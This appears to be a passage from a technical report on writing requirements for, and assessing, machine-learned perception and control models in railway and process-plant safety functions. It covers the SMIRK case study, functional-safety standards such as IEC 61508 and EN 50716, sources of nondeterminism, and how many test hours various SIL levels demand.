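Perception models need the same link to physical consequences. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses an aircraft's safety assessment to derive a requirement for a model that detects a certain airport sign during taxiing. The average probability of not detecting the sign must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. This limit applies to the logic that combines several pictures into one confirmed detection, so the model may miss the sign in some pictures.

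This choice of unit has a large effect. Suppose the tunnel system takes ten pictures and reports a person if the model finds one in at least five. If the model misses a person in one picture out of ten, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of finding the person in four pictures or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 1.5\times10^{-4}$$

which would meet the airport limit. But ten pictures of the same crouching person in the same dim light are nearly identical. If the model misses either all ten or none, the probability of overlooking the person is 10%. A tender should therefore set the limit per person on the track, and bidders shouldn't be free to assume independent misses.

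### How SMIRK's engineers did it

SMIRK shows how far careful specification can get. The system is required to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the car's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the model judges from the camera picture whether it is a pedestrian. A separate trained filter rejects pictures unlike those the model was trained on. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly, and turned them into measurable limits for the model. Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated pictures not used in its training.

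| Requirement for the model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of pictures within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five successive pictures, in 99% of sequences | 0.13% of sequences fail | 2.3% of sequences fail |

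The model met the limit on false detections only with the filter, and the filter made it miss far more people. The test pictures showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Nearly all the additional misses were of the worker, who was missed 54 times out of about 69,000 without the filter and 2,600 times with it. The development data contained no construction workers, so the filter probably rejected him as unfamiliar. The overall miss rate still met the requirement, even though workers are the people most likely to be on the track in a metro tunnel.

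The last row contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%, and the system with the filter scored between those limits. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system had met every requirement. In a contract, that difference would decide whether the buyer had to pay.

Even the word "false" needed an agreed meaning. The team counted a detection as correct only if the box drawn by the model overlapped the true outline enough:

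$$\frac{\text{area shared by both boxes}}{\text{total area covered by the two boxes}} \ge 0.5$$

A pedestrian therefore counts as a false detection if the box around them is badly drawn, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues report spending substantial time getting their own project members to agree on what these measures mean, and bidders would need the same explanation.

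In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the system braked at the first possible moment every time. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, because the pedestrian started only 15 metres away in one and 20 metres away in the other. The system had met its requirement to start braking. A buyer who cares about collisions has to write a requirement about collisions, and that requirement has to cover the distances at which braking can't prevent one.

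The team also specified the data, under four headings, and traced each data requirement back to the model requirements it supports:

- Relevant: pictures show roads within the operating domain, from the position of the car's own camera.
- Complete: pictures cover all viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 m, walking and running, and partly hidden pedestrians.
- Balanced: the set contains enough women, men and children, and pictures without pedestrians.
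- Accurate: every pedestrian has a label, and each box includes the whole body and is at most 10% larger than necessary.

This list is adapted from one in an earlier project, with the word "sufficient" replaced by something more specific. The same change is useful in a tender, because a supplier will take "a sufficient range of lighting" to mean whatever range it already has. Rare cases need their own minimum count, or the supplier can meet the total with easy pictures.

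This work covered a deliberately easy operating domain, a single-lane country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The pictures came from a simulator with little variety, so the results don't carry over to real roads. The team also left attacks out of scope.

### Human eyesight as a reference

A buyer can refer to what people can see instead of listing every acceptable level of dirt or darkness. Hu and colleagues require that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the model's either. To measure how much change people can tolerate, they showed about 2,000 online participants pictures with eight kinds of degradation, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and the participants said whether it contained a car.

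An image-quality formula scored each degradation from 0, no visible loss, to 1. For frost, people's accuracy began to drop significantly at 0.84. The resulting requirement is that the model's accuracy $m$ satisfies

$$m(\text{pictures with frost up to } 0.84) \ge m(\text{original pictures})$$

A second version compares only the model's answers before and after the degradation, so it needs no correct labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91. None of 13 published models met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close on the second version. Most drops in accuracy were small, such as from 99.6% to 99.1% for ResNet-50 with frost. The largest was about eight percentage points, for a model working on low-resolution pictures with altered contrast.

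The method gives bidders a common, checkable limit, but a limit measured in one setting doesn't apply to others. The frost limit was 0.61 for the low-resolution pictures instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues have tested only the recognition of cars in single pictures, not finding objects within a scene. A glance of 0.2 seconds is also a low standard for a dispatcher who can study a screen for several seconds. A metro could rerun the experiment with its own control-room staff and tunnel pictures, which would take little staff time compared with labelling a training set.

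The requirement is also relative, so a model that recognises a third of the original pictures and a third of the degraded ones passes. The buyer needs an absolute limit on errors as well. Human eyesight is the wrong reference where people can't see well enough to be safe.

### Relations between outputs

Software testers use a related technique, metamorphic testing, when they don't know the right answer. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output responds as it should. If the tunnel-camera model reports "not clear" for a picture, it should report the same when the tester mirrors the picture or darkens it slightly. Hu and colleagues note that existing metamorphic tests can change an input so much that a person could no longer recognise it. Hu and colleagues' own limits, which are based on human perception, prevent this.

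For the plant controller, this may be the most practical kind of requirement, because nobody can list the correct command for every set of measurements. If $h$ is the heating command, $p$ the pressure and $z$ all other measurements, the buyer could require

$$h(p+\delta,\ z) \le h(p,\ z) \quad \text{for } \delta > 0$$

so that higher pressure never leads to more heating. A tester can try millions of combinations on a computer. A process engineer first has to confirm that the relation holds throughout normal operation, start-up included. Passing proves consistency only. A camera model that always answers "clear" passes every mirror test.

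### A draft operating domain for the tunnel

These limits apply only within an operating domain. The illustrative draft below extends SMIRK's headings to the tunnel. Its values are invented, and a real operator would take them from a site survey.

| Heading | Draft limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Track and walkway, 5 to 60 m from the camera | Marked positions on the tunnel plan |
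| Operation | No train in view; at least two working cameras | Signalling data and camera status |
| People | Up to ten, at least 80 cm tall; standing, sitting, crouching or lying; at least 30% visible to one camera | Staged tests with staff and dummies |
| Objects | Anything longer than 30 cm between the rails | Staged tests with tools, bags and trolleys |
| Light | 5 to 500 lux at rail level, including one failed lamp in three | Light meter |
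| Air and lens | Visibility of at least 80 m; test chart readable | Dust sensor and daily chart picture |
| Camera | Named model and settings; position within 2 cm | Inspection after maintenance |
| Outside any limit | Report "not clear" | Tests just beyond each limit |

Two bidders would interpret this much more similarly than "detect any person on the track". The last row is the hardest to deliver because the system has to detect that it has left the domain. Sensors can measure light and dust, but not whether 30% of a body is visible. SMIRK's filter also had this problem. When it examined the whole picture, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not an unfamiliar object. When it examined only the area around the object, it was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres.

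The model also keeps working just outside its limits, but it performs poorly there. SMIRK missed children in 0.6% of pictures within 80 metres and in 24% beyond that distance. Narrowing the domain improves the measured score, but the operator still needs another safeguard for people outside it.

A specification can also miss combinations of conditions. Dim light, dust and a crouching person can each be within limits even though the model has never encountered all three together. Three settings for each of six headings make 729 combinations. SMIRK's engineers cut 2,430 possible encounters to 25 by covering every pair of settings at least once, which leaves most combinations of three untested. Some things on the track, such as a person under a tarpaulin, will not fit any row.

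The table doesn't exclude attackers either. Someone of ordinary height who stands in good light and holds a printed adversarial pattern is within every limit. A control-room operator would see that person at once, so the principle that the model should see what a person sees covers this case. But the eight degradations that Hu and colleagues tested don't include printed patterns, so the buyer would have to add them to the list.

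## What do functional-safety standards say about machine learning?

A tunnel-camera model that met every limit in that draft operating domain would still need a safety assessor's approval, and assessors work from standards that assume people wrote the software. As of October 2026, neither IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, nor its railway counterpart offers an ordinary route to approving a trained model in a safety function. Committees are still drafting documents that may provide one.

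### How the standards judge software

A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, but nobody can determine a program's failure rate by examining its code. CENELEC's railway software standard, *EN 50716:2023*, states that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software has no faults. Like IEC 61508, it therefore assesses software largely by how the developers worked. Both standards list techniques and grade each one for every SIL as highly recommended, recommended, without recommendation or not recommended. EN 50716 also makes some techniques mandatory.

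Traceability connects the techniques. In IEC's example, a pressure valve must open within two seconds at 2.6 bar. The requirement gets a number, a designer assigns it to a module, and a programmer writes the line that compares the pressure with 2.6. A tester then raises a simulated pressure past the threshold and times the response. An assessor can follow the number forward to the test, or start from any line of code and find the requirement behind it. A line with no requirement, or a requirement with no test, needs an explanation.

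The first three columns below come from EN 50716, and the last applies each technique to a trained model.

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Highly recommended | Mandatory | No requirement leads to a particular weight |
| Coding standard | Highly recommended | Mandatory | Covers the code that runs the model, but not the weights |
| Tests that take every branch in the code | Recommended | Highly recommended | A few pictures may take nearly every branch |
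| Performance testing of the whole software | Highly recommended | Mandatory | Applies as usual |
| Impact analysis before a change | Highly recommended | Mandatory | Retraining can change every weight |

Branch tests are useful for a conventional program because it takes different paths through its code in different situations. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images can give full coverage and still reveal almost nothing about the model's mistakes.

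ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, explains in more detail why traceability breaks down. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. Safety measures also affect one another. If the supplier adds pictures of crouching people to address one hazard, the retrained model may get worse at recognising people behind cabinets, and no one can test the effect of the new pictures in isolation. The report describes formal verification of a whole AI system as "hardly possible".

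Requirements can still be traced through the software around the model. Programmers write the libraries that evaluate the network and the service that passes images to it, and an assessor can check these in the usual way. Some requirements on the model itself can also be traced. TR 5469 cites two IEC documents on sensors that protect people. These documents break person detection down into measurable functions, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Those functions can be specified regardless of the technology that performs them.

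### The "not recommended" entry

The current software part of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its table of architecture techniques has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, AI has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is not recommended at any higher level. A developer can still use such a technique, but has to record the reasons and agree them with the assessor.

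Read literally, the row concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system. On that reading, it covers neither the tunnel-camera model, which detects people, nor the plant controller, which runs the process while a separate valve performs the safety function. Another part of the standard is favourable to AI in one role. According to a passage quoted by Analog Devices, AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels", meaning in a channel built differently from the main one.

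Many readers take IEC 61508's row on AI far more broadly than its wording supports. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes the standard as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures, and holds it partly responsible for the slow adoption of AI that could cut emissions from power plants. Reading the row literally doesn't help a supplier much, though, because the standard's other techniques still apply, and an assessor could reject a learned safety function for lack of traceability without citing that row.

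IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for the software part, lists the third edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The entry's summary of changes doesn't mention the fault-correction row, which TR 5469 described in 2024 as under review. It does mention a separate annex on "data driven systems", but the 2010 edition uses that phrase for software that engineers configure with data, so the annex may have little to do with trained models. Traceability stays in the new edition, in a new table of activities that span the whole software life cycle.

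The clearer change is in Part 1, the general requirements, whose scope now clarifies the position of AI through a "software technology class", according to IEC's catalogue entry. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft on the comment site of BSI, the British standards body, gave the full rule in its scope. IEC 61508 would apply to Class I software by itself and to Class II software together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft offered only a safety integrity level (SIL) for the hardware that runs the software. The IEC entry doesn't include this rule, so a buyer would need to check whether the published text does.

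### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 defines the classes. Technology is in Class I if developers can build and review it using existing safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards aren't enough but additional methods can make up the difference, and in Class III if no known methods can. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The libraries in the tunnel system would be Class I, while a deep network is more likely to be Class II or III.

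The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes what the AI does in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can decide automatically | The tunnel-camera model sends "clear" straight to the signalling |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, can't decide automatically | A model in the shutdown system reports a suspected sensor fault |
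| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system; the resulting function can (B1) or can't (B2) decide automatically | A model helps to design the logic of the relief valve |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The plant controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A maintenance forecast on its own network |

For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, the report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", built from existing risk-reduction concepts and additional methods. For Class III, according to the report, no sufficient set is known at any of these levels. The existing concepts are sufficient for every class only at level D.

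The tunnel-camera model is at A1, the most demanding level. Its supplier would have to argue that the model belongs in Class II, using the kind of evidence SMIRK's engineers gathered. If a dispatcher looks at every picture and the model only adds warnings, its level could drop to C, which TR 5469 assigns to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. Level C would no longer be correct if dispatchers stopped looking and relied on the warnings.

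The plant controller almost exactly matches the report's example for level C, a technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. A relief valve therefore neither exempts the controller from scrutiny nor moves it to level D. At levels A1 to C, the table permits only training before use, so the controller has to be a frozen model.

TR 5469 offers two ways to supply the missing evidence. Engineers can try to extract understandable rules from the finished model, and if they succeeded completely they could treat it as Class I. The report regards this as generally the harder way and devotes more space to the other, which examines how the supplier built the model. Four questions about the data are central to it. In the tunnel they might be:

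- Does every hazardous scenario, such as a person lying between the rails, appear in the data?
- Do the test pictures cover the reasonable variations, including different clothing, lighting and distances?
- Are there enough pictures of each variation, and are they different enough from one another?
- Does the answer stay the same when a picture changes in a way that a person would ignore?

The report is not binding. It gives methods but no pass mark, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same tunnel data support Class II.

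In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) doubts that TR 5469's description of an AI system is general enough. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, for instance to make a prediction. Ladkin compares this with a learned flight controller, which sends commands to actuators and gets feedback on their effect only through sensors. He concludes that the report's considerations don't directly apply to such controllers. This rests partly on treating a prediction as the typical output, although, as he acknowledges, the report gives it only as an example. Still, the plant controller has the same feedback loop as his aircraft. The report's four questions about data suit a camera better than a controller whose commands affect the conditions it faces next.

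ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The ISO/IEC catalogue entry for the examples, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Several drafting stages normally follow a committee draft. If the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the rule from the draft scope, the approval of Class II software will depend on this series.

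### Railways, aircraft and cars

The railway standard, EN 50716, is stricter than IEC 61508. It lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without limiting it to fault correction, and marks it as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation either way for software at basic integrity, below SIL 1. Countries have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716, so new projects will soon stop using its predecessors.

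CENELEC is amending the standard without relaxing it. Its draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The stated purpose is to clear up misunderstandings. CENELEC says AI standards for safety-critical railway uses are at too early a stage to justify less restrictive provisions. It also wants to make explicit that the table containing the AI row is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. This could make it easier for a supplier to use a model to help write tests for a door controller, but it wouldn't make the tunnel-camera model easier to use. CENELEC gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

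The railway standard's advice against machine learning at every SIL is a problem for driverless trains. The German project safe.trAIn set out to make AI safe enough for driverless regional trains, which run through open country where many kinds of obstacles can be on the line. According to its keynote slides (safe.trAIn, 2025), a driverless train needs perception, a module to prevent incidents, a digital map and a remote control centre in addition to the equipment of a train that drives itself under a driver's supervision. The project named obstacle detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge and assumed that only machine learning could currently provide it.

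The project's slides call AI a "black box" and describe building dependable systems with it as a big challenge. Earlier timetables were optimistic. Milburn and Erskine (2019) reported that the French operator SNCF hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2025, but *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* found in 2026 that railways were not yet using AI to detect obstacles on the rails. The standards do not fully explain the delay, because a detector also has to reach the required failure rate.

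Aviation regulators started from the learning process. In a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which requires the developer to show control over the data and training, and to show that the model generalises within a defined operating domain. The proposals cover AI that assists or works with a person, and leave more autonomous systems for later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to go with such rules. Learned flight control existed long before these proposals. Ladkin describes NASA's flights in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces had failed. Engineers checked such controllers by simulating very large numbers of flight conditions, and the flights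 took place over a nearly empty desert with a pilot on board.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with AI in cars. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Perception models can cause the second kind of harm, since they can miss a pedestrian without a fault in any component. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 have to derive safety requirements for the AI element and its data, and support them with a safety argument. The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a safety case, but it concentrates on what the developer has to argue and leaves open how. According to its preface, conformance doesn't guarantee a safe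 vehicle.

Railway and plant buyers can use these documents as models for evidence, but the documents don't meet the requirements of an assessor who works to EN 50716 or IEC 61508. A car maker's argument also doesn't transfer easily to a rail tunnel, because a train, unlike a car, often can't brake within sight of an obstacle.

### Joining security to safety functions

None of the safety standards addresses attackers in much detail. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 requires the hazard and risk analysis to cover malicious acts, but otherwise refers readers to IEC 62443 and to IEC TR 63069, a report on coordinating safety with security. EN 50716 also leaves security to other standards, though it mentions the conflict between fast security updates and thorough safety approval.

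*Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) links security to functional safety for machines. It covers how a weakness under each of the seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443 could affect the safety function a control system performs. For the pressure valve, poor system integrity could let an intruder raise the 2.6 bar threshold, and poor availability could keep the command from reaching the valve within two seconds. Poor confidentiality would do little harm unless it exposed a password. The buyer can then justify a high security level for integrity and availability by pointing to a named safety function, instead of demanding SL 3 everywhere.

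The specification also shows what information device suppliers, machine builders, integrators and users should share, which makes it useful outside the machinery sector too. But its countermeasures address conventional attack routes such as remote access, wireless links and portable devices, and it excludes deliberate hardware tampering, such as rewiring or swapping components. An attacker who holds a printed pattern up to the tunnel camera uses none of the listed routes.

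TR 5469 covers that attack. It lists defences that clean up suspicious inputs, alter them at random or combine several models, and reports that researchers have found cases where each fails. It recommends testing defences that alter the input against attack patterns designed to survive such changes. It doesn't relate any of this to a security level. A buyer who wants the hazard "person not detected" to include deliberate deception therefore has to enter it separately in the safety analysis and the security risk assessment, and check that both teams assume the same attacker.

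### Should a learned component perform a safety function?

The case for excluding trained models is that their safety is hard to demonstrate. The safety-software company CLEARSY (2026) argues that railway standards require engineers to master the design process, whereas training produces a new and unknown design. It calls a safety demonstration for machine learning difficult, and possibly impossible. Ladkin agrees that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and notes that statistical evidence remains controversial for safety software. Analog Devices gives an older reason, which is that functional safety depends on simplicity and deep networks are complex.

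CLEARSY also provides one of the better arguments against a ban, warning in its slides that railways that use only proven technologies will end up with limited functions and outdated systems. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a working-group note from the French rail safety authority, considers the conditions under which trained models could be authorised in safety-critical uses, so at least one authority has treated the question as open. The group admitted that it had no expertise in machine learning and offered the note as a basis for discussion with people who do.

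Much of this disagreement is about whether evidence on data, training and test results can replace traceability from requirement to code. The answer can differ by function. The relief valve needs only a simple comparison with 2.6 bar, so a learned version would lose traceability and gain nothing. For recognising a person in a picture, nobody has a conventional program that is traceable and works. The realistic alternatives are a dispatcher watching the screens, who also makes mistakes, or a barrier or laser scanner that detects any large object without classifying it. A metro that can install the scanner has little reason to argue with its assessor about Class II, but a regional railway with hundreds of kilometres of open track doesn't have that option and will probably need the new standards first.

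## How much can acceptance tests prove?

An assessor who cannot trace requirements into a model's weights has to rely much more on test results. Suppliers can mostly control whether a frozen model answers the same question differently on different occasions, the "non-deterministic" behavior that makes some buyers distrust those results. Rare failures are a harder problem, because no practical test run can show directly that a model has a dangerous failure less than once in 11,000 years, the SIL 4 limit.

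### Where the variation comes from

In exact arithmetic, a frozen model would always give the same output for the same picture. Real systems vary for several reasons.

| Source of variation | When it acts | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights and shuffled examples | Each training run | Fix the random seed | Small, but removes only part of the variation |
| Rounding in parallel arithmetic | Training and use | Deterministic settings on one type of hardware and one software release | Often slower |
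| Grouping of requests from many users | Use on a shared server | Software whose result doesn't depend on the group, or a dedicated computer | Slower, or more hardware |
| Random choice of words | Use of a language model | Always take the likeliest word | Less varied text |
| Learning in service | After installation | Freeze the model | The model no longer adapts |

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to 10²⁰, but calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run.

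These tiny differences build up during training. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained ResNet-50 fifty times with the same seed and with different seeds. With the same seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was still 74% of its value with different seeds. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found that variation in a low-level software library can matter as much as changing all the starting weights. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites later work concluding that fixing one component does little to reduce the overall variation.

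With enough care, a training run can be repeated exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one group recorded the random choices made during training, replayed them, and reproduced seven models exactly. This usually works only on the same hardware and software release. A buyer can accept a model without repeating its training, since acceptance tests apply to one particular file. But if an assessor repeats the training and gets an identical file, the buyer has good evidence that the supplier used the declared data and training procedure. The assessor has to pay for a complete training run to do this.

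Language models vary more visibly. *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that found the main cause is the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes how the software splits up its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. *The Unseen Variable*, a second-hand account of the study, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word every time. After the researchers replaced the software routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. In one test reported on the OpenAI forum, the change increased running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

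*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the graphics processors change the answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to different reasoning. If a language model advises control-room staff, the buyer should therefore expect its advice to vary unless the contract rules this out. The tunnel-camera model avoids most of this variation if it has its own computer and processes one picture at a time.

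### Repeatable but hard to predict

A tester who runs one picture through the model a thousand times gets a thousand identical answers but learns almost nothing about how it will handle the next one. A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, because sensor noise alone changes thousands of pixel values from one moment to the next.

Small changes to an input can change a neural network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove or disprove statements about networks. In one set of tasks, the programs had to determine whether changing each pixel of an image by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels out of 255 could alter a road-sign classifier's answer. The winning program found such a change in 36 of 45 cases, and no program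 proved the answer safe in any of the 45. This result is a worst case, because the programs searched for the most damaging change, which would do more harm than random noise, and the classifiers used an unusually coarse type of weight.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, want AI in a safety function to be predictable "in a statistical sense". The assessor must know how often the AI's answers are dangerously wrong, but doesn't have to predict each one. When the model is frozen, the randomness in that rate comes from its inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the same point about ordinary programs, which fail at random only because their inputs arrive at random. A failure rate therefore describes a model at a particular site, and a rate measured in one metro may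 not hold in another with darker tunnels.

### Three divided by the test hours

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After a failure-free test, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining rate satisfies

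$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The table applies this rule to the upper limit of each SIL for functions in continuous use.

| Level | Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours | One system, day and night | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years | 4 months |
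| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years | 34 years |

These are the shortest possible tests. If one dangerous failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and SIL 2 then takes 4.7 million hours. Even a model whose true dangerous failure rate is a tenth of the limit has about a one in four chance of at least one such failure during the minimum test.

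The hours count only under certain conditions:

- The test conditions match later use, including the rare bad nights.
- The hours are independent. A hundred cameras in the same dusty tunnel don't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about dust.
- The model doesn't change. A retrained version starts again from zero.
- Somebody notices every dangerous failure. If the model misses a person and no train comes, the log just says "clear".

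Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their SIL 4 figure matches the table, but their SIL 1 figure is ten times the table's and matches its figure for SIL 2, so a buyer should check which level is meant before copying it. They report that it is hard to accumulate this many hours in practice.

Braband and Schäbe would therefore have the assessor analyse the model itself and give its errors a share of the permitted failures. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, and they reserve half of that allowance for hardware. The AI gets the other 0.05, split equally between wrong classifications and uncertainty about what the model learned from a limited sample. Their model only sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, and they still describe the mathematics as complex. They also pose the challenge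 of making a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when nobody knows the process that produced the points. A camera picture has millions of dimensions instead of two.

### Repairs, speed and staged encounters

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one unit would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

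They also looked at the usual practice of testing, repairing and testing again. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bug removals in the data. Each remaining bug was rarer than the last and took longer to find. By extrapolating, they estimated that the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear. This assumes that each repair leaves the rest of the program no worse, which is doubtful for a retrained model.

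Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently and each test is quick. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, reaching Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. The tunnel-camera model, which makes ten checks an hour in this report's example, is fairly close to this case. To show SIL 4, it would have to process 3 billion pictures without a dangerous error, which a hundred computers could do in about 35 days at a tenth of a second per picture.

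However, one camera taking ten pictures an hour would need 34,000 years to collect 3 billion, the same figure as in the table. Someone also has to decide the right answer for each picture, which would take one person 475 years without a break at five seconds per picture.

Nearly all those pictures would show an empty tunnel, but the dangerous error can happen only when a person is there, so staged encounters use the testers' time much better. Suppose again that someone is on the track at one check in every 1,000 hours and that each miss lets a train through. For SIL 2, the model may then miss at most one person in 1,000. By the same rule of three, 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would show that, and they would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. SIL 4 would take 300,000 encounters, or nearly six years of continuous testing.

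The shortcut relies on knowing how often people enter the tunnel. If they enter ten times as often as the operator thinks, the same 3,000 encounters support only SIL 1. The test encounters also have to resemble real ones, and metro staff in a planned exercise may not move like frightened trespassers.

For the plant controller, a simulator running 1,000 times faster than the real process could cover 3 million hours in about four months on one computer. But simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare, because the results describe only the simulated plant. If the simulator does not model sticking valves, a failure-free run gives no information about how the controller handles them. The problem is worse if the supplier trained the controller in the same simulator, because the controller may depend on the simulator's errors.

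Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They later recalled that a requirement of less than one failure in 10⁹ hours for some critical systems had prompted them (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

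Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that people who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, because testing can support SIL 1 and perhaps SIL 2 even though it can't demonstrate SIL 4. A buyer who skips testing because of that limit gives up useful evidence.

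### Two models instead of one

A buyer who combines two weaker systems to reach SIL 4 still has to test the pair as one system, with as many encounters as a single model would need. If two tunnel models each miss one person in 300, and their misses are independent, together they miss about one in 90,000. But Butler and Finelli consider independence the weak point of software built in several versions. Separate teams make some of the same mistakes on the same hard inputs, and at very low failure rates no experiment can rule this out. Two models trained on different data may still both miss a person in dark clothes against a dark wall.

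### Starting from a belief

Bayesian methods begin with a stated degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few such beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $a$, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most a looser limit $b$. The worst case is that the rate is exactly $a$ with probability $\theta$ and just above $b$ otherwise. After $T$ failure-free hours, the confidence is at least

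$$\frac{\theta e^{-aT}}{\theta e^{-aT} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

Suppose the component's failure rate is either 10⁻⁸ per hour or 10⁻⁶ per hour, the SIL 2 limit. If the assessor is 90% sure of the lower rate before testing, about 750,000 failure-free hours give 95% confidence in SIL 2, a quarter of the 3 million hours in the table. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs almost the full 3 million.

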